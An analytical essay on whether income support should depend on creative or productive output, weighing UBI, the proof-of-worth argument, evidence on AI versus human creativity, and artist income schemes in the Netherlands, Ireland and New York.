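# Whether economic support should depend on creative or productive output

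## Support, contribution and worth: the terms of the question

Political philosophers and social policymakers have long disagreed about what gives a person a right to an income. Some hold that people must earn their living by contributing something of value, and that a society that pays them regardless is unfair to those who contribute. Others hold that a society owes its members some support whatever they produce. The best-known policy for providing such support is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no obligation to work.

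Supporters of a recent variant of the first view argue that if software and robots take over most production, creativity will be the contribution left to humans, so people should earn their support through creative work. This is one of a wider group of proof-of-worth arguments, according to which people must show that they produce something of value before anyone owes them economic support.

Existing welfare states lean towards the first view. In *Citizens or Workers?*, the sociologist José Antonio Noguera (2005) describes the European pattern after the Second World War as two tiers of benefit. The better tier replaced the wages of people who had paid in through their jobs, and the lesser tier supported people who had never built up rights to the better one or had used them up. Both tiers relied on conditions, including means tests and contribution tests. A means test makes support depend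 on what a person already has, while a contribution test makes it depend on work done, work sought or output shown. A benefit can have either test without the other, and some countries pay child benefits and basic pensions with neither, based on age alone.

### "He that will not work shall not eat"

The contribution test dates back at least to the New Testament, where a letter traditionally attributed to Paul tells the Christians of Thessalonica that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. The Greek uses a verb meaning "to be willing", so Working Preacher's *Twenty-third Sunday after Pentecost*, a commentary for clergy, reads the saying as aimed at people who can work but choose not to, not at the ill or disabled.

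In the spring of 1609, the saying "he that will not worke shall not eate" became law in the English colony of Jamestown. In *The Generall Historie of Virginia, New-England, and the Summer Isles* (1624), Captain John Smith recalls announcing it to the settlers, with an exception for anyone disabled by sickness. Thirty or forty industrious men, he said, would not feed a hundred and fifty idle ones. He also put up a public table of "every mans deserts" to encourage the good and shame the rest. After rats got into the corn, he ruled that any man who gathered less food in a day than Smith himself would be put out of the fort until he mended his ways or starved. The healthy also had to gather food for the sick.

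Smith reports that only about seven of 200 colonists died in nine months, and he credits the order. But he portrays himself as the hero of his book, and the same chapter records other help. For sixteen days the local people brought in at least a hundred squirrels, turkeys, deer and other animals a day, and many of the settlers went to lodge with them.

Three centuries later the Bolsheviks turned the saying against the idle rich. Article 18 of the first Soviet constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, *Russian Federation 1918 Historical* (1918), makes work every citizen's duty and adopts the motto "He shall not eat who does not work." Article 64 gives the vote to people who live by labour "productive and useful to society", to those who keep house for them, and to workers who can no longer work. Article 65 denies it to people who live on interest or property without working.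 That October, the Soviet of People's Commissars' decree *Universal Labor Duty* (1918) imposed compulsory labour but exempted people under sixteen or over fifty and the incapacitated, and temporarily exempted women before and after childbirth.

Versions of this rule have tested different things. The letter to Thessalonica requires willingness to work. Smith first required work, then a daily quota of output once food ran short. The Soviet version tested where an income came from and whether the labour behind it was useful. None of the three depended on what a buyer would pay, and both Smith's rule and the Soviet one made allowance for people who could not work.

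In *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, the political theorist Karl Widerquist (1999) criticizes modern market economies for applying the rule unevenly. Someone with enough land, shares or government bonds can eat without working, while a person who owns none of these must work for others. Widerquist allows that a work-or-starve rule might be fair if it bound everybody, but he objects to one that binds only people without property.

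### Worth, merit, market value and claim

Telling someone to prove their worth conflates at least four things. A person's moral worth is the standing they have as a person, which is why rescuers don't ask what a drowning man does for a living before pulling him out. The merit of their work is how good it is by the standards of its kind, such as whether a bridge holds or a translation is accurate. Market value is what others will pay for the output, and it shifts with fashion, customers' incomes and the number of competing sellers. A claim on income is an entitlement to receive money, which may rest on a contract, ownership, need or membership of a community.

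Smith's table at Jamestown shows how easily these ideas merge. He took a tally of work, treated it as a record of what each man deserved, posted it to shame people, and ran the colony's food supply on the same principle. Philosophers use "desert" to mean what a person merits because of what they have done. An argument from desert tries to derive a claim on income from the merit of someone's work. That step needs defending, because one often exists without the other.

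In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2020), the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt gives the example of a shoe factory where a hundred workers stitch 2,000 pairs a day. The owner buys robots, keeps all the workers on the same hours, and now turns out 4,000 pairs. Until competitors catch up and prices fall, profit doubles and wages stay the same. The workers produce twice as much, but the extra income goes to whoever owns the machines. Nieswandt argues only that this is not obviously just. One could think that the people who work with a new tool deserve part of what it adds.

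She also points to an asymmetry in public attitudes to income. Income comes from work, capital or the government, and she describes people living on either of the last two as living off the work of others. Yet the public tends to regard income from capital as merited and income from the state as donated. She explains this by saying that people see a property right behind the first and charity behind the second. This is an inference from research on attitudes that did not test it directly, but it fits the long habit of calling benefit claimants idle but not shareholders. If she is right, many apparent judgements about people's contribution are really judgements about what kind of claim they have to their income.

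### Universal basic income and its relatives

The usual definition of UBI comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners founded in 1986. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is periodic, so a single grant does not qualify. It is cash, and recipients decide what to spend it on. It goes to individuals, not households. It is universal, so everyone gets it. It is also unconditional, with no means test and no requirement to work or show willingness to work. Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, adds that people in the movement expect it to last for a substantial time, and that many would accept a residence requirement.

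Whether the payment must be enough to live on is disputed. BIEN (2016) records a debate among members at a congress in Seoul. Adriaan Planken, speaking for a European campaign group, wanted an income that would keep people out of poverty, which by the European Union's measure means at least 60% of the national median. Others, including BIEN's co-founder Guy Standing, worried that a threshold would exclude people working on smaller, partial schemes. The members left the amount out of the definition and addressed it in a separate, non-binding resolution, which favours a payment high enough, alongside other social services, to help eliminate material poverty.

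The definition is still disputed. Nieswandt's own definition requires a basic income to be enough to live on, and she calls anything less a top-up to some other income. Widerquist would keep BIEN's wording. He compares the choice to the difference between a "minimum wage", which can be set at any level, and a "living wage", which by definition cannot. BIEN (2026) included a member's proposal to change the definition in the published agenda for its August assembly.

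Since November 2025, the Marshall Islands government has made quarterly, individual payments to eligible citizens without conditions on their behaviour, according to BIEN's *How basic income became impossible to ignore* (2026). The first payment was worth about US$200 per person, in a country where many workers earn less than that in a week. Whether this is a basic income or a top-up depends on whether the definition includes the size of the payment. Size also matters to the dispute over contribution, because a small UBI reduces the pressure to work or starve but does not remove it. People who cannot live on the payment still have to sell their labour or something else.

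Several other policies resemble UBI but differ from it in one or two features. Conventional means-tested assistance goes only to people with low incomes and usually requires those who can work to look for a job. Some schemes drop the work requirement but still select their recipients. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* calls this a guaranteed income. It counts as an unconditional income here because recipients get regular cash without having to work, seek work or produce anything.

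A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous, also has no work requirement, but the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Suppose someone with no earnings gets $10,000 a year, and the payment falls by 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $15,000 then gets $4,000 and ends up with $19,000. The payment reaches zero at $25,000 of earnings, and people who earn more than that pay tax.

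Suppose instead that everyone receives $10,000 and pays 40% tax on all earnings. The person earning $15,000 receives $10,000, pays $6,000 and again ends up with $19,000. In both schemes, final income is *G* + (1 − *t*)*Y* and the break-even point is *G*/*t*, where *G* is the guarantee, *t* is the rate and *Y* is earnings.

Widerquist's 1999 paper treats basic income and the negative income tax as interchangeable because both unconditionally guarantee that nobody's income falls below the poverty level. BIEN distinguishes between them, and Widerquist later recounted that its founders added the words "without means test" to exclude the negative income tax. The similarity matters more than the difference to whether support should depend on output, since neither scheme has a contribution test.

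A one-off capital grant, or basic capital, gives each person a lump sum on reaching adulthood. Nieswandt notes that writers often trace the idea to Thomas Paine. It also has no contribution test, but it is not a regular income, so someone who loses the money at twenty-two receives nothing more from it at thirty. Participation income, which the economist A. B. Atkinson proposed, is a regular payment with a broad contribution test. It goes to everyone who contributes in a recognised way, including through care, study or voluntary work.

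### The proof-of-worth argument in bare form

Stripped of its variations, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Society owes economic support only to those who contribute.
2. People show that they contribute only by producing output that others value.
3. So society owes economic support only to those who produce output that others value.

The argument depends on the word "only" in the second premise. If valued output is just one sign of contribution among several, a person who produces none might still be contributing, and the conclusion does not follow. The word "value" is also ambiguous, since it can mean merit or market value. A test of market value is easy to apply, but an unpaid parent fails it. The parent could pass a test of merit, but then somebody has to judge whose work is good enough. An argument that relies on merit to be plausible but measures market value is using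 the word in two different senses.

Taken literally, the first premise also implies that people too ill to contribute should get no support. Hardly any of its defenders want that, so the premise needs an exemption for people who are unable to contribute. But "unable" could mean unable to do any work, or unable to do work that anyone will pay for.

The rival positions differ over which premise to reject. Defenders of the creative version accept both but narrow the second so that only creative output counts. The political philosopher Stuart White accepts something close to the first and rejects the second. As Noguera summarises him, citizens who willingly share in what society produces owe a contribution in proportion to their abilities, and care and community work can count towards it. White adds that the state must first have acted against poverty, class inequality and workers' vulnerability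 in the market, a condition that people who quote him against claimants tend to forget. His view underlies the reciprocity objection to UBI, which holds that able people who take a share without contributing treat contributors unfairly. Participation income is the policy that best fits his view.

Other critics reject the first premise. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that part of any society's wealth, such as land and natural resources, is nobody's product, so everyone has a claim to a share of it. Others base the claim on need, dignity or freedom rather than on who produced what. Noguera objects to any conditions, and complains that linking social rights to employment treats citizens "as if they were on probation".

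One popular case for UBI is that automation will make most human work superfluous and that society should support the superfluous workers. This case rejects neither premise, and Nieswandt observes that it leaves the ordinary view of merit unchanged. People would still get support because they cannot work, as they do today, and the only difference is that nearly everybody would be in that group. So someone can favour a UBI and still accept the proof-of-worth argument, with its exemption for inability extended to almost the whole population.

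### Six cases

Each of these people separates things that the argument treats as going together.

- A surfer at Malibu is fit, could find a job and prefers the waves. Noguera traces him to a 1988 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, and he has been the standard objection to UBI ever since.
- An unpaid carer spends her days washing, feeding and lifting her disabled father. Nobody pays her, though an agency would charge by the hour for the same work if she stopped.
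- A painter has worked full days for twenty years and has never sold a canvas. The paintings may be poor or they may be ahead of their time, and the sales record cannot settle which.
- An heir lives on dividends from shares that his grandmother bought, and has never held a job. He has a secure claim on income, and no official asks him to show that he is looking for work.
- An illustrator lived by drawing book covers until her publishers began to generate them with AI. She draws as well as she did before, so the market value of her work has collapsed while its merit has not.
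- A woman has an illness that keeps her in bed most of the week, and her doctors do not expect her to recover. If she has a claim to support, it cannot rest on anything she makes.

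## The argument that human creative work earns people their support

The creative version of the proof-of-worth argument begins with a forecast about machines and ends with a claim about income.

1. Machines will do nearly all routine work more cheaply than people can.
2. People will still make creative work that others value.
3. Someone who makes work that others value earns an income by it.
4. So people should earn their support through creative work.

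The argument is appealing because it would let a society keep the link between contribution and livelihood after most jobs had gone. People would earn their living by doing something that many already do for pleasure.

The second premise can mean two things. In the uniqueness version, people make creative work that machines cannot match. In the human-origin version, machines might match it, but buyers will still want a person's work because a person made it. Better models directly threaten the first version but not necessarily the second, much as a perfect copy of a Vermeer sells for less than the original.

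Writers who come close to this argument mostly defend its second premise, but don't say that people who make nothing should go without support. On human uniqueness, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, describe a common hypothesis that humans have a lasting advantage in taste, and cite the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art". In the trade press, Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* similarly predicts that illustrators who understand the value of their "humanity, experience and irreplicable perspective" will thrive.

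The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the most careful case for the value of human origin. When automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms, and richer people spend more of their money on things they value partly for the person who provides them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and it includes nurses, teachers, therapists and tailors as well as artists. Imas answers the complaint that not everyone is creative by saying "You don't need to be Picasso." A person's involvement only has to make a product feel as if one person made it for another.

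Imas predicts where jobs will be, but this does not settle what anyone owes a person who fails to get one. The argument requires an answer to that question as well as a correct prediction.

### Can machines match human creative work?

In the largest comparison, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024) tested 100,000 people against a range of language models on the Divergent Association Task. The task is to list words as different in meaning as possible, and software scores the distances between them. Some models beat the human average. The most creative half of the people outscored every model, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*.

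Listing unrelated words is very different from writing a novel, and the models tested were from the now-old GPT-4 generation. Other tests of this kind conflict. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites some experiments in which people did better and others in which models did, and attributes the disagreement mostly to differences in method. Newer models do not always score higher on creativity. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that advanced model families gave more appropriate but less novel answers than smaller ones, and they suspect that training pushes models towards safe choices.

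Comparisons of finished work are more useful here than word lists, since people make a living from finished work. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. They gave three AI models the same instructions. 28 expert readers and 516 general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

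The expert readers strongly preferred the human writing at first. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that, by majority vote, they chose it for quality 82.7% of the time. General readers already favoured the AI's. After the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a model on each author's complete works, the experts favoured the AI's writing too. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that an expert would now pick the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and a general reader 70%.

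A defender of uniqueness can answer that this was a contest in imitation, which suits a machine trained on everything the author wrote. The passages were also short. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment avoids the imitation problem, because its participants could design whatever they liked.

The researchers set up a small market in computer games. Each human designer started from a bare version of a familiar game, such as falling blocks, and improved it over three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the result between rounds. In the competing games, an AI model wrote the instructions, but it got only one attempt and could not test anything. Buyers then bid their own money to play each game in place of the basic one.

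In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games with a human designer. The researchers then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. Buyers offered more for the professionals' games than for the amateurs', but still less than for the AI's. They also rated the AI's games as more creative, and the uniqueness version of the argument depends most on people being better at creativity. No small group of brilliant human designers stood out at the top.

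Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI. They changed their minds as soon as they read its idea for a game, before playing it.

Each game took minutes to make and about a minute to play. Conlon and Schwardmann think the results apply to the kind of creative work that sustains many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where stars dominate. The uniqueness version of the argument may therefore still hold for exceptional people. But the argument is meant to justify support that replaces wages for a whole population, so it requires ordinary people to outdo the machine, and the evidence suggests they don't.

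### Do people value work because a person made it?

Researchers test how much people value human origin by showing them identical work under different labels. In the largest set of these tests, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers rated the same piece of creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped write it, largely because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The team tried humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

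The size of the effect varies between studies. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, alongside imitations by GPT-4. Some of the 556 participants saw correct labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. Participants favoured whatever carried the human label by 13.7 percentage points. AI models judging the same passages favoured it by 34.3 points, so a society that used AI to screen creative work for human merit would get more biased judgments than its citizens would make. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect on enjoyment or perceived creativity among 254 readers of very short stories, although readers assumed that the "human" stories had taken far longer to write.

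Higher ratings for human-made work help support its creators only if people also pay more for it. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Conlon and Schwardmann tested buyers who had to spend real money on games. Without labels showing who made each game, buyers offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones. With labels, they still offered 6.0 cents more, and the change was well within chance. Buyers had noticed the labels, which they later recalled correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

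An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel offers evidence that people pay for human origin, but in a different kind of object. People bid for physical art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas attributes the difference to people regarding anything an AI helped make as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

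These results are compatible. Being made by a person seems to add the most value to something scarce or personal, and little to a file that anyone can copy, which is what much paid creative work produces.

For a preference for human art to support artists, buyers also have to know who made the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online quiz in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, allowing for differences between people and between pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. So people do prefer human art, but AI-generated pictures can satisfy that preference if viewers believe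 a person made them.

*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines online communities where people commission digital art and demand that artists they suspect of using AI draw in front of them. An honest artist can pass, but has to spend unpaid time on the test because a stranger had doubts. If economic support depended on a human having made the work, a welfare office would need a similar test for everyone.

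Market figures can make the premium for human work look larger than it is. *Dream machine* (2026) notes that AI-generated music gets 1% to 3% of streams and credits much of the rest to an "Authenticity Premium" for artists whose human authorship listeners can verify. But those artists also have record labels, tours and years of publicity. Unknown human musicians without these also get few streams, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from human authorship and how much from being well known.

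Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that the relational sector will grow as Imas expects. In a comment on the essay, Trammell notes that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet societies are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero. Trammell's explanation is that people keep getting new things to buy as technology advances. Imas answers that the relevant category is far wider than performers, and that the relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That figure supports the forecast about jobs, but it does little to support an argument about creative work, because most of those people teach, nurse or serve food.

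### What AI has done to creators' incomes

An artist can be better than a machine and still lose the job, because buyers also look at the price. Suppose a buyer thinks an artist's picture is worth *H*, including any premium for its human origin, and a machine's picture is worth *M*. If the machine's picture costs *c*, the most the artist can charge is *c* + (*H* − *M*). As *c* falls towards zero, that maximum falls towards *H* − *M*, the difference in value.

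Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3% of what their human writers would charge, which implies a human fee of roughly $27,000. A publisher who cared only about money would hire the writer if the human text were worth at least roughly $27,000 more than the machine's. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw output into a coherent novel, which would narrow the gap.

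The clearest evidence of an effect comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on the site after a popular image generator launched in October 2022. Comic artists faced less competition because early generators often failed to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Relative to the comic artists, illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1%, and those with links to commercial sites cut theirs by 14.3%. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. The study does not measure income, but many artists on the site depend on attention to sell subscriptions and commissions.

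Surveys of creators are gloomier, though people who have lost work have more reason to answer them. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professionals, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects, including fewer job opportunities. In a British survey, 58% of photographers had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). A January 2026 report by five British creators' organisations campaigning for regulation found that 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, according to Publishers Weekly. The report's figure for illustrators who had lost commissions, 26%, also appears in the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), from a January 2024 poll, so it is too old to show the effect of recent models.

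Other figures are less bleak. An illustration survey described by The Daily Cartoonist (2025) found that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) combined payroll data with household and panel surveys and concluded that artists' tasks were shifting without immediate harm to the labour market as a whole, but left open the possibility of later harm. UNESCO projects significant income losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026).

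The evidence shows that AI has taken commissions from some creators, most clearly illustrators, but does not yet show a general collapse in artists' pay. Art already paid poorly before image generators existed. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that British visual artists whose main occupation was art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year, 47.5% less in real terms than in 2010. The figures end in 2023, so image generators can explain only the last part of the fall.

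### From valued work to a right to support

Even if human creative work keeps its value, selling it does not by itself establish a right to support. The buyer of a picture owes the seller the price. That does not tell us what society owes people who sell nothing, and their support is in question.

One way to close the gap is to predict that nearly everyone will become an artist of some kind once machines free people from drudgery. Fortune (2016) reported a version of this hope from the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who suggested that people might want to write music or invent things but cannot because they depend on an employer for their pay. Reich wanted people to have a universal basic income first, so that they could then do creative work. Under the proof-of-worth argument, people would have to create before they had the security that was supposed to make creating possible.

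Most people may not want to earn their support through creative work. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that more than half of American adults do some artistic activity and that 2% centre their lives on it. The essay gives no source for the 2%, so the number deserves little weight. It also denies that money explains the gap, which is hard to reconcile with what British artists earn. Still, its main point does not depend on an exact figure, because plenty of people who sing in a choir or paint at weekends would hate to do it for a living.

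The same essay warns that activities change once a society officially treats them as people's purpose. A painter who must show output every month has a reason to paint quickly and to repeat whatever the assessor liked last time. Conditions on support that are meant to secure creative work could therefore produce much work that nobody would have made for its own sake.

Basing support on the market value of creative work is also a problem because recognition often comes late. Vincent van Gogh is the standard example. A reader's comment on BIEN's website recalls that the public of his time found his paintings awkward and ugly, and that he was poor and lived on his brother's money. A test of market value would have denied him support in the years when he was making work now worth fortunes, and recognition after his death came too late to support him. For every such painter there are many who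 are never discovered, and the test cannot distinguish between the two groups during their lives.

Creative markets also tend to concentrate their rewards. A recording can reach a million listeners for little more than it costs to reach ten, so the most popular performers can serve nearly everyone. The blogger Idiomdrottning, who paints and writes, describes in *Utopian ghouls* a world in which the village troubadour must compete with the biggest stars or starve. Even if the public spent heavily on human music, the money could support a few hundred people very well and leave everyone else with nothing. Fratto, in *After automation*, reports earning more from hand-drawn explanatory videos, which millions of people watch each month, than from an earlier career in finance. That is good evidence that people will pay for human-made work, but millions of creators could not all attract audiences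 that large.

If Imas is right that relationships will often be what people value, a different inequality follows. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get relational jobs through people they know. Someone shy, disliked or new in town would then have a weaker claim to a livelihood than someone popular, and popularity is hard to defend as a measure of contribution.

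Infants and many seriously ill people produce nothing they can sell. Defenders of the argument would exempt them, but the exemption is very hard to limit when the test is creative work. Most healthy adults can dig, carry or serve, while few can make art that strangers will pay for. Exempting everyone who can't make such art may exempt most of the population, and refusing to exempt them will leave some people hungry because they lack talent.

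Another problem with the uniqueness version is that it makes each person's claim depend on a comparison with machines, which keep improving. Someone whose stories were slightly better than a machine's one year might find them slightly worse the next, after a company released a new model. The writer would have done nothing differently and would need just as much food. A right that can be lost this way gives people little security, which is much of what they want from a right to support.

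Human origin is a more lasting basis for a claim to support, because improving a machine does not make it a person. People could still lose that claim if buyers stop caring who made things or can no longer tell.

### A reason to fund art

The defender's best reply is to concede that subsistence should not depend on creative work, while still holding that such work is admirable and gives society a good reason to pay for art. Governments already fund museums and orchestras because these benefit the public, and they can fund individual artists for the same reason, as Ireland now does with a regular payment.

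This is a strong position, partly because it makes judgements of quality tolerable. A grants panel that overlooks the next Van Gogh makes a bad decision about art, but if it also controlled his only income, it would leave him without food.

But accepting this reply means giving up the central claim of the proof-of-worth argument, that only valued output entitles people to support. If artists who fail to get a grant are still owed enough to live on, something other than their output must explain why. The reply also makes art one public good among many, so artists have to compete for money with parks and libraries. A commentary on ZNetwork welcomes Ireland's scheme but objects that reserving money for "creatives" still assumes that people must justify their income by what they do. This objection is sound if the payment is the only support on offer, but much weaker if everyone can already afford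 to eat.

The philosopher Tim Dean (2023), in *AI is not the real enemy of artists*, goes further and would separate income from work, perhaps through a UBI. Dean expects this to produce far more amateur art and accepts that much of it would be poor, because he thinks the act of creating is valuable in itself. That intrinsic value may be a good reason to want people to have time to paint, but it can't determine who deserves an income, since anyone who tried painting would qualify.

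The painter who has never sold a canvas fails a market test. The uniqueness of the paintings might still justify support if they are as good as the painter hopes, but somebody would have to judge that now. Their human origin does not help, because a 44% premium for human-made work adds nothing to the price of a picture nobody wants. An arts council could reasonably fund the painter or decline to, but neither decision would settle whether the painter should have enough to eat.

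The illustrator's case is a bigger problem for the argument, because she used to qualify for support. Under the uniqueness version, her claim ended when a generator became good enough and cheap enough for book covers. Under the human-origin version, she could look for customers who want a picture by a person. She may find some, since The Daily Cartoonist's report mentions private commissions and prints sold at conventions as good sources of income for many illustrators. She may also have a separate claim if the generator learned from her covers. But if she finds too few customers, she has no claim to support under this argument, however well she draws.

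## Income schemes for artists and what applicants must prove

Any income scheme for artists must define who counts as an artist. The Netherlands once required applicants to submit their art, while Ireland requires documents that show a professional career and then chooses recipients by lottery.

### The Dutch exchange of art for income

From 1949 to 1987, Dutch visual artists who could not live on their sales could exchange works for an income from the authorities. In 1956 the arrangement became the Beeldende Kunstenaars Regeling (BKR), or Visual Artists' Scheme. An artist offered paintings, prints or sculptures to the local council, and a committee judged them. If the committee accepted the work, the artist received money for a set period and then had to submit more.

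The BKR combined a test of output with a test of need. Artists who sold well did not qualify, and a committee, rather than buyers, judged the work. A painter who had never sold a canvas could have lived on the scheme for years if the committee liked the paintings.

Councils and the national government hung some of the works in offices, schools and hospitals. But the supply depended on how many artists needed money, not on how much art public buildings could use, so hundreds of thousands of pieces accumulated, many in storage. After the scheme closed, the state gave away much of its share, some of it to the artists who made it.

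The number of artists in the BKR grew from a few hundred around 1960 to more than three thousand in the early 1980s, and its cost rose too. Critics complained that committees accepted weak work and that some artists made pieces mainly to hand in. In 1987 the government, which was cutting public spending, closed the scheme and put money into grants and commissions with stricter selection.

Rising numbers did not in themselves mean the scheme had failed, since it existed for artists who couldn't sell their work. The warehouses filled up because the scheme took art in exchange for money. Taxpayers got something for their money, as the proof-of-worth argument requires, but had little use for much of it.

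### Ireland's pilot

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts does not require recipients to provide works in return. Its pilot ran from August 2022 to February 2026 and paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year before tax. *BIA Report 2025* (2025), an interview study of recipients, quotes the scheme's aim, which was for arts workers to earn more from their art and rely less on other jobs.

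Just over 9,000 people applied for Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts (Oireachtas, 2022). Officials found 8,209 of the applications eligible (Oireachtas, 2023) and drew the 2,000 recipients from these at random. About 1,000 other people formed a control group and received a small payment for taking part (Baker, 2026). Because recipients were chosen at random, later differences between the groups are probably effects of the basic income.

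After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Government of Ireland's press release *Basic Income for the Arts*. They also produced more works, spent more money on their practice, worked less in other sectors and were less likely to experience depression and anxiety. The payment did not change what they charged for commissions or how likely they were to do unpaid work in the arts.

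Many recipients in Ireland's pilot were still poor. In October 2024, 30% could not afford two or more basic items, compared with 50% of the control group and 15.7% of the general population, according to Basic Income Today's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot*. The first-year results in Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists* show no change in the time recipients spent on housework, care or volunteering outside the arts, and one extra hour of leisure a week.

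These results count against the fear that artists with a secure income would stop working. But they come from surveys, and recipients knew their answers would influence whether the payments continued, so they had a reason to report working a lot. Producing more works also does not mean producing better ones. In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) praise the trial's rigour but say it could be improved.

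### What the €1.39 counts

The pilot's best-known result is that society received €1.39 for every €1 of public money. This figure comes from a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, which the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* summarises year by year. The net cost was about €72 million, after subtracting tax receipts and savings on other welfare payments. The following breakdown adds up the yearly benefits and divides them by that cost.

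| Benefit, 2023 to 2025 | Total | Per €1 of net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' wellbeing | €79.9 million | €1.11 |
| Cultural value for audiences | €16.9 million | €0.24 |
| Extra earnings from the arts | €21.8 million | €0.30 |
| Lost earnings from other work | −€19.2 million | −€0.27 |
| Tax on the change in earnings | €0.9 million | €0.01 |
| Total | €100.4 million | €1.39 |

Excluding wellbeing gains, the return is €0.28 per euro spent. After subtracting lost wages from other jobs, each recipient's earnings rise by only about €435 a year. According to the same press release, arts income rose by over €500 a month on average while other earnings fell by about €280, a much larger net gain than its own table shows.

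The analysis converted improvements in recipients' life satisfaction into money, which came to about €13,300 per recipient per year. In the first-year results, recipients scored more than half a point higher than the control group on a ten-point scale. If that gap is typical of the whole pilot, the analysis valued one point of life satisfaction for one year at up to roughly €27,000. Halving that value would reduce the return to about €0.84 per euro, and the pilot would appear to lose money.

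The €16.9 million in audience value came from estimates of what people would be willing to pay for cultural events. In the Adam Smith Institute's *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*, Tim Worstall compares this figure with the €72 million cost and calls the scheme a loss. He says that recipients enjoyed getting free money, but that their enjoyment does not justify taxing everyone else.

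Worstall is right that most of the measured benefit went to the artists themselves. But calling the rest of the €72 million a loss is misleading, because most of it moved from taxpayers to artists, who could spend it. The analysis compares the euros taxpayers gave up with the monetary value assigned to artists' gains in life satisfaction, so it can show a net benefit whenever money does more for recipients than for taxpayers. That may well be true of artists who can't afford basic items, but it may be just as true of cleaners in the same position.

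The €1.39 is therefore mostly evidence for giving money to people with low and insecure incomes. Only the €0.24 measures what the public got from the art. The minister nevertheless presented the figure as an economic return on investing in artists, which fits a longer habit in Irish policy. *A policy review of Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme* (O'Brien and Clancy, 2022) describes a framework that began with the Arts Act of 1973 and came to require economic outcomes in exchange for state support.

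### Creatives Rebuild New York

An American programme, Creatives Rebuild New York, had a less favourable result on earnings. It was funded by philanthropic foundations and paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. To qualify, applicants had to be artists and in financial difficulty.

Common Ground's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month* compares recipients with applicants the programme had not selected. It reports that recipients moved time out of jobs they did mainly to survive and into creative work. They earned significantly less outside the arts, and their total earnings from work averaged about $11,600 a year less, almost as much as the $12,000 a year they received.

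The researchers do not claim that the payments caused a fall of that size, because a few commissions or cancellations can greatly change an artist's income in any year. If the estimate is roughly right, the artists ended up with about as much money as before and more time for art. Their contribution would be smaller if measured by market value, but the programme presumably gave many of them what they wanted, and the extra creative work may have value that their earnings do not show.

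### The 2026 scheme: three proofs and a lottery

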